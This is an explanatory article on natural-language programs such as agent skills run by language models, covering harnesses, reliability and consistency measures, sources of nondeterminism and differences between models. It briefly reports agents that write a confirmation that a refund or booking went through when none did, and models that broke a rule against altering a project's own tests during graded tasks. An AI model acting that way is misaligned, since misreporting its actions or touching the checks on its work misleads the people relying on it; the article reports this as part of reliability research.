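# Natural-Language Programs Run by Language Models: How Reliable They Are and Why Results Differ Between Models

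## What does it mean to run a program written in ordinary language?

A natural-language program is a set of instructions in ordinary language, meant for repeated use, that a large language model carries out directly. A large language model is software that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It produces an answer by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. People first used such models mainly to answer questions and draft prose, but now also give them standing procedures for tasks such as investigating a server failure, reviewing a contract or handling a refund. In *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025) use the term "natural language programming" for writing prompts (instructions in natural language) that a system built on a language model evaluates. The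 model then acts as the interpreter, which in ordinary computing is the software that reads a program and carries it out line by line.

A shop might give its customer-service system the following program.

1. Find the customer's order.
2. If the item arrived damaged and the order is recent, refund it.
3. Otherwise offer store credit, unless the customer has complained before.
4. Get a manager's approval before any refund over $100.
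5. Tell the customer what you did, log the case, and stop.

A new employee could start work with these five lines. If a language model works from them instead, the shop needs to know whether the model will treat the same case the same way twice, and whether another company's model would treat it differently.

### Writing code once or reading the text at every run

The shop could ask a model to turn the five lines into code. In the resulting Python program, step 2 might become a condition that the order is flagged as damaged and was delivered within the past 30 days. The English doesn't mention 30 days, so the model had to choose the number. But it chose only once, anyone can see the number in the file, and the same limit applies to every later customer. "Vibe coding", a phrase the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025 for describing software to a model and letting it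 write the code, is programming of this sort. *PlanCompiler* (2026) describes a strict version. A model draws up a plan, a conventional compiler turns it into a Python file, and the system never calls the model again, even if the file fails. The same plan and inputs always give the same file, but the model may draw up a different valid plan next time.

Alternatively, the shop gives the model the five lines with each customer's message, and the model works out what to do from the text. It then has to interpret "recent" again for every customer. The English itself is the program only in this arrangement, since in the other it was the specification for the program, a Python file.

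One good reason to accept the extra uncertainty is that some tasks are hard to write in ordinary code. A customer who writes that a lamp "was basically in two pieces" has reported damage, but it is hard to write code that recognises this in all the ways people might put it. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) calls such tasks fuzzy functions, which are easier to specify with words and examples than with symbolic code. It proposes a halfway arrangement in which a neural compiler reads the description once and produces a file of about 23 megabytes. A small fixed model then runs that file on each input, so a neural network still produces every answer.

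A program can also mix code and interpreted English. Cheng and colleagues built a system, Nightjar, that lets a Python program contain English instructions with access to its variables. In their example, a loop contains an instruction to carry out the user's request on a graph of paper citations, and to break out of the loop if the user wants to finish. When the user types "Exit, please", the model reads the variable that holds the request and directs the system to jump past the end of the loop, though no line of Python tests for the word "exit". On six requests over a graph of 25 papers, the Nightjar program passed 83% of the time, against 33% for a version with hand-written connecting code, which also called a model but made it regenerate the whole graph for each update. The Nightjar program took 77 seconds on average, and the other version took 31. Six requests are too few to settle much,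 but they illustrate why programmers might leave details to the model and how doing so can make a program slower.

### Earlier attempts

People wanted to program in English long before language models existed, and the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra attacked the idea as foolish in the late 1970s. For most of its history, programming in English meant translating English into code. *AIOS Compiler* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2024) traces this work back to George Heidorn, who used hand-written rules to turn an English dialogue into a program. Vadas and Curran later built a prototype that parsed certain English instructions into Python, and Mihalcea and colleagues did similar work on descriptions of procedures. Many early systems needed a small formal language designed for each subject, which made them laborious to extend to new subjects. In 2016 Desai and colleagues offered a general method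 for building translators into such languages. Ernst trained a neural network to turn English descriptions of file operations into bash commands.

Another approach was to restrict the English. In sEnglish, a language that engineers have used for spacecraft control, the author first defines the concepts and their attributes, and each sentence then compiles into exactly one procedure call. A page of it reads like stiff technical prose, but the resemblance to ordinary English is a little misleading because the author has fixed in advance what every sentence does.

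In all these systems, the machine ultimately ran code. Large language models made it possible to omit the code. By 2024, Xu and colleagues had a system called CoRE that used a model to directly interpret programs written as English steps.

### The software around the model

A language model by itself only produces text. To look up an order or move money, it needs other software, called the harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as a model plus everything around it that lets it act. Hugging Face uses "harness" more narrowly, for the loop that calls the model, handles its requests and decides when to stop, and counts the standing instructions and tool descriptions as "scaffolding". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms. The broader sense of "harness", which includes scaffolding, is more convenient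 for asking what besides the model affects a result.

A run of the refund program goes roughly as follows. The harness assembles a text that begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the customer normally never sees. The program's five steps could go there. The harness then adds descriptions of the available tools, such as one that finds an order and one that issues a refund, followed by the customer's message. The model reads this text and generates a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and gives its inputs. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of another tool call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the harness of the company's coding agent, describes this "agent loop" as the core of every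 AI agent.

In a simple loop of this kind, no component tracks the current line of the program. A Python interpreter records which instruction it has reached and moves on to the next, whereas in the refund agent, the model's next tokens determine whether step 4 follows step 3. Wu, Yang and Murali (2026) conclude in *Imprompt* that we can't assume a model will execute the commands of a prompt in the right order. Conditionals and loops in a prompt mainly express what the author wants, and other software has to enforce the order if the author needs a guarantee.

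The model's closing message is also an unreliable record of what happened. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A refund agent can likewise write a confirmation for step 5 when no refund has gone through.

### Skills and other forms

Natural-language programs have many names at work. They include a company's service policy placed in a system prompt, and a standard operating procedure or checklist that an agent follows. Microsoft Azure's *Plugin Marketplace* describes how engineering teams package investigation runbooks, compliance checks and procedures for verifying a deployment so that other teams' agents can use them.

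The most common package is the skill. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open specification that any agent tool can adopt. A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, the file opens with a short metadata block with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The specification requires no particular format for them but recommends step-by-step instructions, examples and common edge cases. The folder may also contain scripts for the agent to run, reference documents, and templates or data.

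An agent loads a skill in stages. At startup the harness shows the model only each skill's name and description, which take up about 100 tokens per skill. If the model judges that a task fits a description, the agent loads the whole SKILL.md, and it opens the other files only as it needs them. The model therefore decides whether to load the program before reading any of its steps. In *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) point out that no compiler or type checker verifies this selection, and that a vague description may keep a good skill from running.

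One of Anthropic's own skills, for building elaborate web pages, begins by running a script that sets up the project. The second step is an instruction to develop the page by editing the generated code. This is most of the work, and the skill leaves the details to the model. The third step runs a script that bundles the code into one file. The fifth is to test the result, which the skill marks as optional. Skills commonly mix scripts and written instructions in this way. The two scripts will do much the same thing whichever model starts them, but the results of the other steps depend on the model.

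Most skills are short. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) found a median body of 169 lines, or 687 words, across 138,133 distinct files. In an earlier and smaller collection, Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, measured a median of 1,414 tokens, though the longest file had 116,239. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, studied 84,200 skills and found plenty of procedure and background knowledge but little explicit guidance on checking a result or recovering from a failure. They included only skills with more than three recorded changes, so their sample omits the many files that people wrote and then left alone. The refund program also lacks such guidance, with no instruction for what to do if step 1 finds no order.

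The number of public files of this kind has grown very quickly. On one marketplace, Ling and colleagues counted 2,179 skills on January 16, 2026 and 40,285 on February 5. By July, Destefanis and colleagues could collect 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. About half were exact copies, which left 1,877,981 distinct texts. Large providers also publish skills, and *@skills* (2026) lists 138 official ones from Amazon's cloud division and 92 from Google. These figures count published files, some of which may never have been run. They also exclude private repositories, where companies presumably keep most of their internal procedures.

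### What a programming language has and English lacks

Suppose a customer bought a lamp for $95 and paid $12 for shipping. The parcel came 24 days ago, and she now writes that the base arrived cracked. She had written to the shop once before, in the spring, about a late delivery.

One careful employee counts 24 days as recent and refunds the lamp's price of $95. That is under $100, so he needs no manager. He tells the customer, logs the case and stops. A second employee, equally careful, has always worked in shops with a 14-day return window and does not count the order as recent. She goes on to step 3, finds the letter from the spring, counts it as a complaint and withholds the store credit. The five lines include no alternative to the credit, so she tells the customer that the shop cannot help, logs the case and stops. Even if she had counted 24 days as recent, she might have included the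 $12 shipping, which would have brought the refund to $107 and required her to wait for a manager. Both employees could defend what they did by pointing to the text.

By contrast, when two JavaScript engines produce different results for the same line of code, their makers can usually establish which one is wrong. The language's standard contains a grammar, which determines whether a text is a program at all, and a definition of each construct, largely as step-by-step algorithms. TC39, the committee responsible for JavaScript, also maintains a conformance test, *Test262*, which is a collection of small programs with known correct results. It held more than 50,000 test files in May 2025, and the committee still did not consider its coverage complete. Ecma International's *ECMAScript Test Suite* (2016) gives the standard precedence if a test conflicts with it.

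Conventional languages also leave some choices open. The C standard, for instance, lets each compiler choose whether the basic character type can hold negative numbers. But the standard labels such choices "implementation defined" and requires conforming compilers to document them, as GCC's *C Implementation-Defined Behavior* does, so programmers know where compilers may differ. In the refund program, nothing marks "recent" as a word that interpreters may read differently.

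Conventional programming languages are not always precisely defined either. Most language standards are largely English prose, and the English description of how Java programs run several tasks at once gave implementors too little guidance. Perl became popular without any specification, and its users settled questions of meaning by running the only interpreter. This works when everyone accepts a single interpreter as the authority. Several companies sell language models, but none of the models is accepted as the authority on what English instructions mean.

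Wu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of a fixed set of basic instructions underneath a prompt. A Python statement reduces to operations with exact definitions, whereas a prompt reduces to a probability distribution over further text. They conclude that a prompt language has no formal meaning of its own and gets one only from a particular method of turning it into calls to a model. Different methods can give the same prompt different meanings. *LLMON* (Hind, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve properties that conventional programming has and prompting lacks, including defined execution, error checking and portability between models. It overstates the difference on at least one, line-by-line maintenance through version control, since Huang and colleagues traced skills through 750,898 recorded changes on GitHub.

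Existing checks for natural-language programs cover little. The skill format's validator examines the metadata and naming rules, so the refund program would pass with its steps in any order, or with step 4 missing. *PromptMN* (2026), which proposes a notation of special keywords for prompts, suggests a small set of test prompts to check whether a model handles the keywords correctly. They would rely on a plan and a log of reasoning that the model itself writes. These tests could catch a model that ignores a keyword. But to test a model on the cracked lamp, someone would first have to decide the right answer, which the five lines do not settle.

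## How is reliability measured, and does one model give the same result twice?

Suppose the shop's owner decides that anything up to 30 days counts as recent and that a refund covers the price but not the shipping. The customer with the cracked lamp should then get $95 without a manager's approval, and the shop can now test a model on the case.

Correctness is the simplest measure to check, and here it means whether the customer received the $95. Adherence is the share of the program's applicable requirements that a run satisfies, including the order of steps. An agent that pays the $95 but never logs the case gets the right result but doesn't adhere fully. Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs on the same input agree, whether right or wrong, so an agent that turns the customer away every time is perfectly consistent.

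Agents can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. τ-bench is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, in which agents deal with simulated customers, such as an airline's. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, succeeded in only 20.5% of its runs on the airline tasks, yet Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists its outcome consistency as 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. It mostly failed the same tasks every time. GPT-5.2 followed a short list of rules, such as refunding the right amount, about 95% of the time, but Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that it completed only 60% of the tasks.

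An agent can also earn credit for its result while breaking a rule. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks. For 14 of the tasks, a run scored zero if it broke a condition such as leaving the project's own tests untouched. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero for this reason in 11 of its 500 runs, and those 11 runs would otherwise have averaged 43% of the available credit.

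### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures, pass@k and pass^k, summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. With p = 0.9, a program is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs but has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight.

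Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several attempts, test them and keep one that works. The shop runs the program once for each customer and can't easily take back a mistaken refund, so pass^k is closer to what it needs.

The software company Sierra introduced pass^k with τ-bench in June 2024. Agents built on models such as GPT-4 succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and on only about 25% when they had to succeed eight times in a row. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, agents would succeed eight times in a row on only about 0.4% of tasks. The agents must therefore have handled some tasks dependably and failed others most of the time.

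Two agents with the same average success rate can therefore have very different pass^k scores. A refund agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every kind of case has a pass^8 of 43%. An agent that always succeeds on nine kinds of case and always fails on a tenth, equally common kind has the same average but a pass^8 of 90%. A shop would much prefer the second agent, because it can identify the tenth kind and send those customers to an employee.

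The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, ran 16 models five times on each of 100 programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 53.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 52.8%, but Claude solved 43% of the problems all five times and Gemini only 36%. Vrdoljak and colleagues' tests show the same reversal among much newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five runs on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but GPT-6 Astra earned it in all five runs on 15 tasks and Claude on only 9.

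### Separating the model's effect from chance

Suppose the shop tries models A and B once each on the same message, and A gives a refund while B offers store credit. Each model might have done the opposite on another run, so this result isn't enough to show that they understand the program differently.

Suppose model A refunds in a share p of its runs and model B in a share q. One run of A and one run of B disagree if A refunds and B doesn't, with probability p(1 − q), or if B refunds and A doesn't, with probability q(1 − p), for a total of p + q − 2pq. Two runs of A disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of B with probability 2q(1 − q), so the models disagree with themselves at an average rate of p + q − p² − q². This average is the run-to-run variation. Subtracting it from the disagreement between the models leaves p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)², which is the between-interpreter variation.

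With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, a run of A and a run of B disagree 44% of the time. Two runs of A disagree 32% of the time, and two runs of B disagree 48% of the time, which is more often than a run of A and a run of B do. The average of the two same-model rates is 40%, so only 4 of the 44 percentage points come from the difference between the models.

A single run of each model therefore provides very little information about the gap between p and q, and five runs don't provide much more. When the true gap is 0.2, the typical error in the estimate is 0.28 with five runs of each model, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 40 runs of each. Squaring the gap between the observed rates also exaggerates the models' effect, because chance differences add to it. With five runs of each, the expected squared gap is 0.12, while the true value is 0.04. A better method is to calculate the disagreement rate over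 all pairs of runs from different models, then subtract the average disagreement rate over pairs of separate runs from the same model.

Models have to be compared case by case, because two models could each refund half of all customers and never refund the same one. Testers can average the squared difference between the two models' refund rates, (p − q)², over many cases, which also makes a few runs per case more informative. With more than two possible outcomes, such as a refund, store credit and nothing, they can use half the sum of the squared differences between the models' rates for each outcome. Some researchers instead use entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread.

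*Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in artificial worlds, shows how much results can vary by chance. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each attempted the same 20 worlds three times. GPT solved 11, 13 and 13 of them, and Claude solved 9, 8 and 12. GPT solved more in every round, but its worst round was below Claude's best. The variance between repeated attempts averaged 0.125 for these two agents, which means that two attempts by the same agent at the same world ended differently 25% of the time. The variance specific to each pairing of agent and world was smaller, at 0.086 across all nine agents in the study. However, the random noise in the data also changed between attempts, so some of the 0.125 may not come from the models.

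### Why the same model varies

When a model gives different results for the same input, the cause is usually deliberate. The software that runs a model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model gives. If the model puts 60% on a token that leads to a refund and 40% on one that leads to store credit, some runs will end in a refund and others in store credit. In an agent, the chosen token may also determine the next tool call, which can change what information the model receives later.

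A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but identical requests still often produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time. The usual explanation for the different answers, that the chip does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, is therefore mostly wrong.

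Differences between runs begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up long sums. The model's probabilities can therefore shift slightly depending on how many other people are using the server. If the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, that shift may change which one ranks first.

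In a test in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten calculations took 42 seconds, against 26 for the usual ones. Exact repeatability is possible with a moderate slowdown, but only whoever runs the server can provide it, so a shop that rents a model over the internet depends on its provider.

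Like batch size, the number and version of the graphics chips affect a model's answers at temperature zero, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is largest in reasoning models because they write out long working before they answer, which gives an early rounding difference more text in which to grow. Providers also generally don't let users set the temperature of reasoning models.

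These differences may barely change a total score. *MemCode* (2026) ran GPT-4o mini six times at temperature zero on 1,540 questions about long conversations, and the totals differed by at most 13 questions. In the programming tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score of the seven models but the largest variation between runs of the same task. Its good and bad runs cancelled out over 100 tasks, but a customer could still get one of the bad ones.

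### Fifteen models, five runs each

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026), is the most detailed study of agents' consistency. They first released it in February 2026 and later added newer models. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

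The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. The researchers used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and left out another 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. In the airline tasks, an agent talks to a customer and may change a booking or pay a refund. These tasks resemble the shop's program more closely than GAIA's questions do, since the agent has to apply a company's policy. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

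For each task, the researchers took the share of successful runs, p, and scored consistency as (2p − 1)². A task that succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five scores 1. In their example, an airline agent approves the same refund request in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two, which scores 0.04. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores, averaged over both benchmarks, from 0.55 to 0.87. At 0.55, two runs of the same task differ in whether they succeed about 28% of the time, and at 0.87 about 8%.

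Lower figures from the first version are still in circulation. They are lower because an error in the original formula gave zero to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree. They can still be read as the share of tasks on which all five runs ended the same way. That share ranges from 31% to 77% of airline tasks for the 13 models in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and from 52% to 72% of tasks for the 12 models in Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*.

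Even the corrected score records only whether each run succeeded or failed. An agent that refuses the lamp customer on one run, sends her $107 on the next and gives her store credit on a third has failed all three times, so it counts as perfectly consistent. Actual behaviour must therefore vary at least as much as the score indicates.

The study also compared the agents' actions between runs, using one measure for how often each type of action occurs and another for the sequence of actions. Suppose the refund agent finds the order, gets approval and pays on one run, and finds the order, pays and then gets approval on the next. The types of action match perfectly, but two of the three positions in the sequence differ. Across the 15 models, scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for types of action and from 0.58 to 0.78 for sequence, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "what but not when" pattern.

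Some of that gap comes from the measures themselves, because two runs with the same sequence of actions always have the same mix, but runs with the same mix can differ in order. A different order can also be harmless. It wouldn't matter if the shop's agent logged the case before writing to the customer, but it would matter if the agent issued a refund before the manager approved it. The scores don't distinguish harmless changes in order from harmful ones. They do support the point that a model won't necessarily follow written steps in the same order each time, even if it carries out all of them.

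Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability also seems to depend heavily on the structure of the task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for consistency on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. The airline agent chooses from a limited set of tools, while a GAIA agent can search the web in many different ways.

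### Rewording the request

A model that always gave the same answer to the same text could still change its answer if the text were reworded. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and compared the models' accuracy on the original and paraphrased versions. The models kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy, averaged over both benchmarks. Most of them were more robust to broken tools and error messages than to paraphrasing.

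Newer models do better on this, at least on structured tasks. GPT-5.2 kept 87% of its accuracy on the airline tasks, and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows no loss for GPT-5.5. Several models lost much more on GAIA, perhaps because an agent that interprets a question slightly differently may start a different web search and never recover.

There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. First, the researchers capped each score at 100%, so chance gains after rewording don't offset chance losses, and ordinary run-to-run variation will make models look a little more sensitive than they are. Second, in their example of a paraphrase, a customer asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". That changes the input, so it gives only indirect evidence of what would happen if the shop reworded its five steps.

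Zhou and colleagues compared a detailed and a minimal version of the standing instructions, both with the same content. With the minimal version, the share of problems solved in all five runs fell from 75% to 69% for o4-mini and rose from 43% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These differences are small for 100 problems, but they give no reason to think that longer instructions make every model more consistent.

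### Results from late 2026

Newer models still vary from run to run, and how much depends on the task. They tend to vary least when making a single yes-or-no decision. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents examined simulated financial data and decided whether returns were predictable. Two runs on the same data reached opposite conclusions 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. The older and smaller Qwen3-32B was much less consistent. On data with a weak real pattern, its three runs all agreed for only 15% of the samples, while three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time. With only 20 samples, this result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

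Open-ended answers vary far more. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) gave eight models the same 100 customer comments and asked each model three questions ten times each, such as what customers' main complaints were. They scored how much the list of themes changed between runs, from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. The models scored between 0.62 and 0.88. At 0.6, two lists of five themes share only two. The scores depend on how similar two labels must be to count as the same theme. In further runs with Claude Fable 5, changing that threshold moved the score between 0.36 and 0.81.

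Much of this instability arises because the model invents the themes itself. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 comments, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.10 when the agent could look up a fixed set of themes and a record of which comments belonged to each. The researchers note that this makes the answer steadier but doesn't show that it is right.

Sometimes runs differ because some of them don't finish. *ARIA* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 test a car's infotainment system, running each of six scenarios five times. For each scenario, every run that reached a verdict reached the same one. The differences came from runs that stopped when they hit a limit on steps or retries. In the shop, a customer would sometimes get the right refund and sometimes get no reply, which needs a different fix from an agent that gives conflicting answers.

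It is less clear whether stronger models are more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found the opposite in diagnosing software failures. The share of cases solved at least once in three attempts was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with the stronger model, Sol, than with the weaker one, Luna. But the share solved on some attempts and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. Both results could be right. A stronger model will look more consistent on tasks it almost always solves, because its results have little room to vary. On harder tasks, extra ability may turn consistent failure into occasional success, which lowers consistency even though the model has improved.

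### When a language model does the grading

A short script can check some of the refund program's requirements from the harness's log, such as whether an approval came before a refund over $100 and whether the agent logged the case. It is harder to write a script that checks whether the agent's message told the customer what the agent had done, or whether a letter about a late delivery was a complaint. Researchers often give such questions to another language model, called a judge.

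To check for broken rules, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o read the record of each run and mark any violations of a list of rules. They acknowledge that this judge has reliability problems of its own, so figures such as GPT-5.2's 95% depend partly on what GPT-4o detected.

Judges vary from run to run for the same reasons as other models. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B graded the same 200 proofs four times, and its agreement score ranged from 0.83 to 0.88. Accepting a proof only when three runs all accepted it raised the average from 0.85 to 0.89, because this judge tended to be too lenient. The same rule didn't improve on the best single run of a judge whose errors were already balanced. Repeated runs also don't correct a mistake that a judge makes every time.

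Vrdoljak and colleagues largely avoided the problem by having ordinary software run the submitted code. Model judges accounted for less than 1% of the total grade. This method works when the important requirements have observable results, as they usually do in programming.

The judge must interpret the same vague words in the shop's program as the agent. A judge that takes "recent" to mean 14 days would mark the lamp refund as a violation, while one that takes it to mean 30 days would approve it. If the judge and agent are the same model, they may agree only because they interpret the words the same way. The shop can give the judge the owner's decisions about the 30 days and the shipping, which should make the grades more consistent. But the judge would then have a more precise program than the agent had, so a low adherence score may reflect details missing from the agent's five-line program.

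## How much does the result change when another model runs the same program?

If the shop switches to another model, its refunds may change even though its five-line program stays the same. An early experiment ran identical English programs on different models using CoRE, a system that Xu and colleagues built in 2024. A CoRE program has a stricter layout than the shop's. Each step has four parts separated by colons: a name, a type, an instruction in ordinary English, and a connection to what comes next. A process step carries out its instruction and leads to one other step, a decision step branches on a condition, and a terminal step ends the program. A later step can connect back to an earlier decision to form a loop. In CoRE, step 2 of the refund program would become a decision step, with one connection to a refund step and another to a store-credit step.

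CoRE runs a program one step at a time. The model first picks out any stored results that the step needs, such as the output of an earlier search. The system then builds a prompt from the overall task, a summary of progress, those results and the current instruction. The model responds, using a tool if necessary. At a decision step, the model also judges which condition holds, and that determines the next step. Unlike a simple agent loop, CoRE therefore keeps track of the current step, but the model still has to work out what each step means.

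Xu and colleagues tested CoRE on OpenAGI, a benchmark of tasks whose outputs are text and images, and counted how often each model produced a valid plan. They compared the programs with three other methods: giving the model only the task, asking it to write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought), and showing it worked examples.

| Method | Mixtral, valid plans (%) | GPT-4, valid plans (%) | Gap (points) |
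|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 23.08 | 53.85 | 30.77 |
| Chain-of-thought | 38.46 | 60.00 | 21.54 |
| Worked examples | 46.15 | 83.08 | 36.93 |
| CoRE program | 56.92 | 92.31 | 35.39 |

The same programs worked much better with GPT-4 than with Mixtral, and Xu and colleagues concluded that performance depends on how well the interpreter understands natural language. But GPT-4 was already 30.8 points ahead when neither model had a program, and its lead was largest with worked examples. The programs added 33.8 points for Mixtral and 38.5 for GPT-4, a difference of 4.6. All eight percentages match whole numbers out of 65, so if there were 65 tasks, that difference is three plans. The results include no repeat runs to show whether it is more than chance. GPT-4 may well have understood the programs better, but the results would look much the same if it were simply better at planning.

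### What a program adds for each model

A fairer comparison measures how much each model improves when given the program. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SkillsBench*, with 87 tasks from areas such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. People wrote the programs, called skills, for general classes of problem, and ordinary software checked the results. The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness three times on each task, both with and without the skills. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

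Fifteen of the 18 combinations used the same harness, OpenHands, so differences among those 15 come mainly from the models. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 45.7% of the time and GLM 5.1 passed 32.7%. With the same skills, Claude reached 54.1% and GLM reached 58.4%. General ability on these tasks can't explain this reversal, because Claude did better without skills. This is better evidence than CoRE's that models benefit by different amounts from the same text.

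It still isn't evidence that Claude misread the skills. Claude may already have known more of the procedures and so had less to learn from the text. A model might also fail to open a skill, although Li and colleagues found that this was usually not the main problem and that many failures happened after the agent had opened it.

On OpenHands, shared instructions had little effect on the overall spread of the models' results. The standard deviation of their scores was 9.8 points without skills and 10.9 with them. Excluding the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the standard deviation was 9.0 without skills and 8.0 with them.

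### Programs that make a model worse

In *SkVM*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 118 tasks. Giving a model a skill lowered its score on 15% of tasks overall, and on another 17% the score stayed the same even though there was room to improve. Scores fell on 7% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25% for Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model. Some of these drops must be due to chance, and if Qwen's results vary more from run to run, that would explain part of the difference.

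A program can make a model do worse than it would without one. One skill for making slides recommends PptxGenJS, a library, which is code that a programmer calls from within another program. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 100 with this skill. A smaller model, devstral-small, mistook PptxGenJS for a command-line tool and repeatedly ran commands that didn't work. Whoever wrote the skill had assumed that any reader would know PptxGenJS was a library. Without the skill, devstral-small chose a different library, python-pptx, and scored 95, so its failure came from misreading the skill and not from being unable to make slides.

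Stronger models can also work around problems that a program's author didn't foresee. When Chen and colleagues removed a library that a skill needed, two Qwen models succeeded in only 33–67% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time, but it generated 56–69% more text while it diagnosed the problem and installed the library, a difference that success rates alone don't show.

Errors like devstral-small's could affect many skills. Chen and colleagues used a language model to help classify 15,063 skills that had each been downloaded more than 100 times. About 52% mainly explain how to use particular tools, 28% describe a procedure, and 20% are for creating content such as documents or designs. Three quarters contain fragments of code or commands. The refund program describes a procedure, and any current model could probably carry out its steps easily, though the meaning of words such as "recent"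 remains open.

Some programs are a poor fit for most models. In SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower average pass rates with skills, though by at most 7.4 points. Li and colleagues examined the records and found skills that prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, replaced a better method the agent would have used by default, or directed it to software it couldn't debug. They trace all three problems to skills that present one correct method, with no indication of when it applies and no simpler alternative.

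Programs written by models carry a similar risk. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models attempt tasks in five areas, from editing spreadsheets to searching the web. Five models then turned the records of these attempts into skills. Each of the six models received the skills written from its own attempts and tried new tasks, with three runs per evaluation. The skills lowered performance in about 25% of the 150 combinations of skill writer, skill user and area. The share was 47% for household tasks in a simulated home and 13% for spreadsheet editing and software repair.

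Of the 37 losses, 20 were smaller than two points, so many could be due to chance. The pairings also don't isolate the effect of the model running the skill, because each model received a skill based on its own experience. In a separate test, Huang, Xu and colleagues gave one spreadsheet skill to all six models. It raised every model's score, by 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by as much as 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. A second skill, drawn from the weakest model's attempts, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points.

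### Changing the name, wording or content

These comparisons show that some models benefit from a program more than others, but not which part of the text matters. In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) changed one property of a skill at a time. They tested 12 models on 300 logic problems, each a chain of rules about invented categories. The skill explained how to apply such rules from premise to conclusion.

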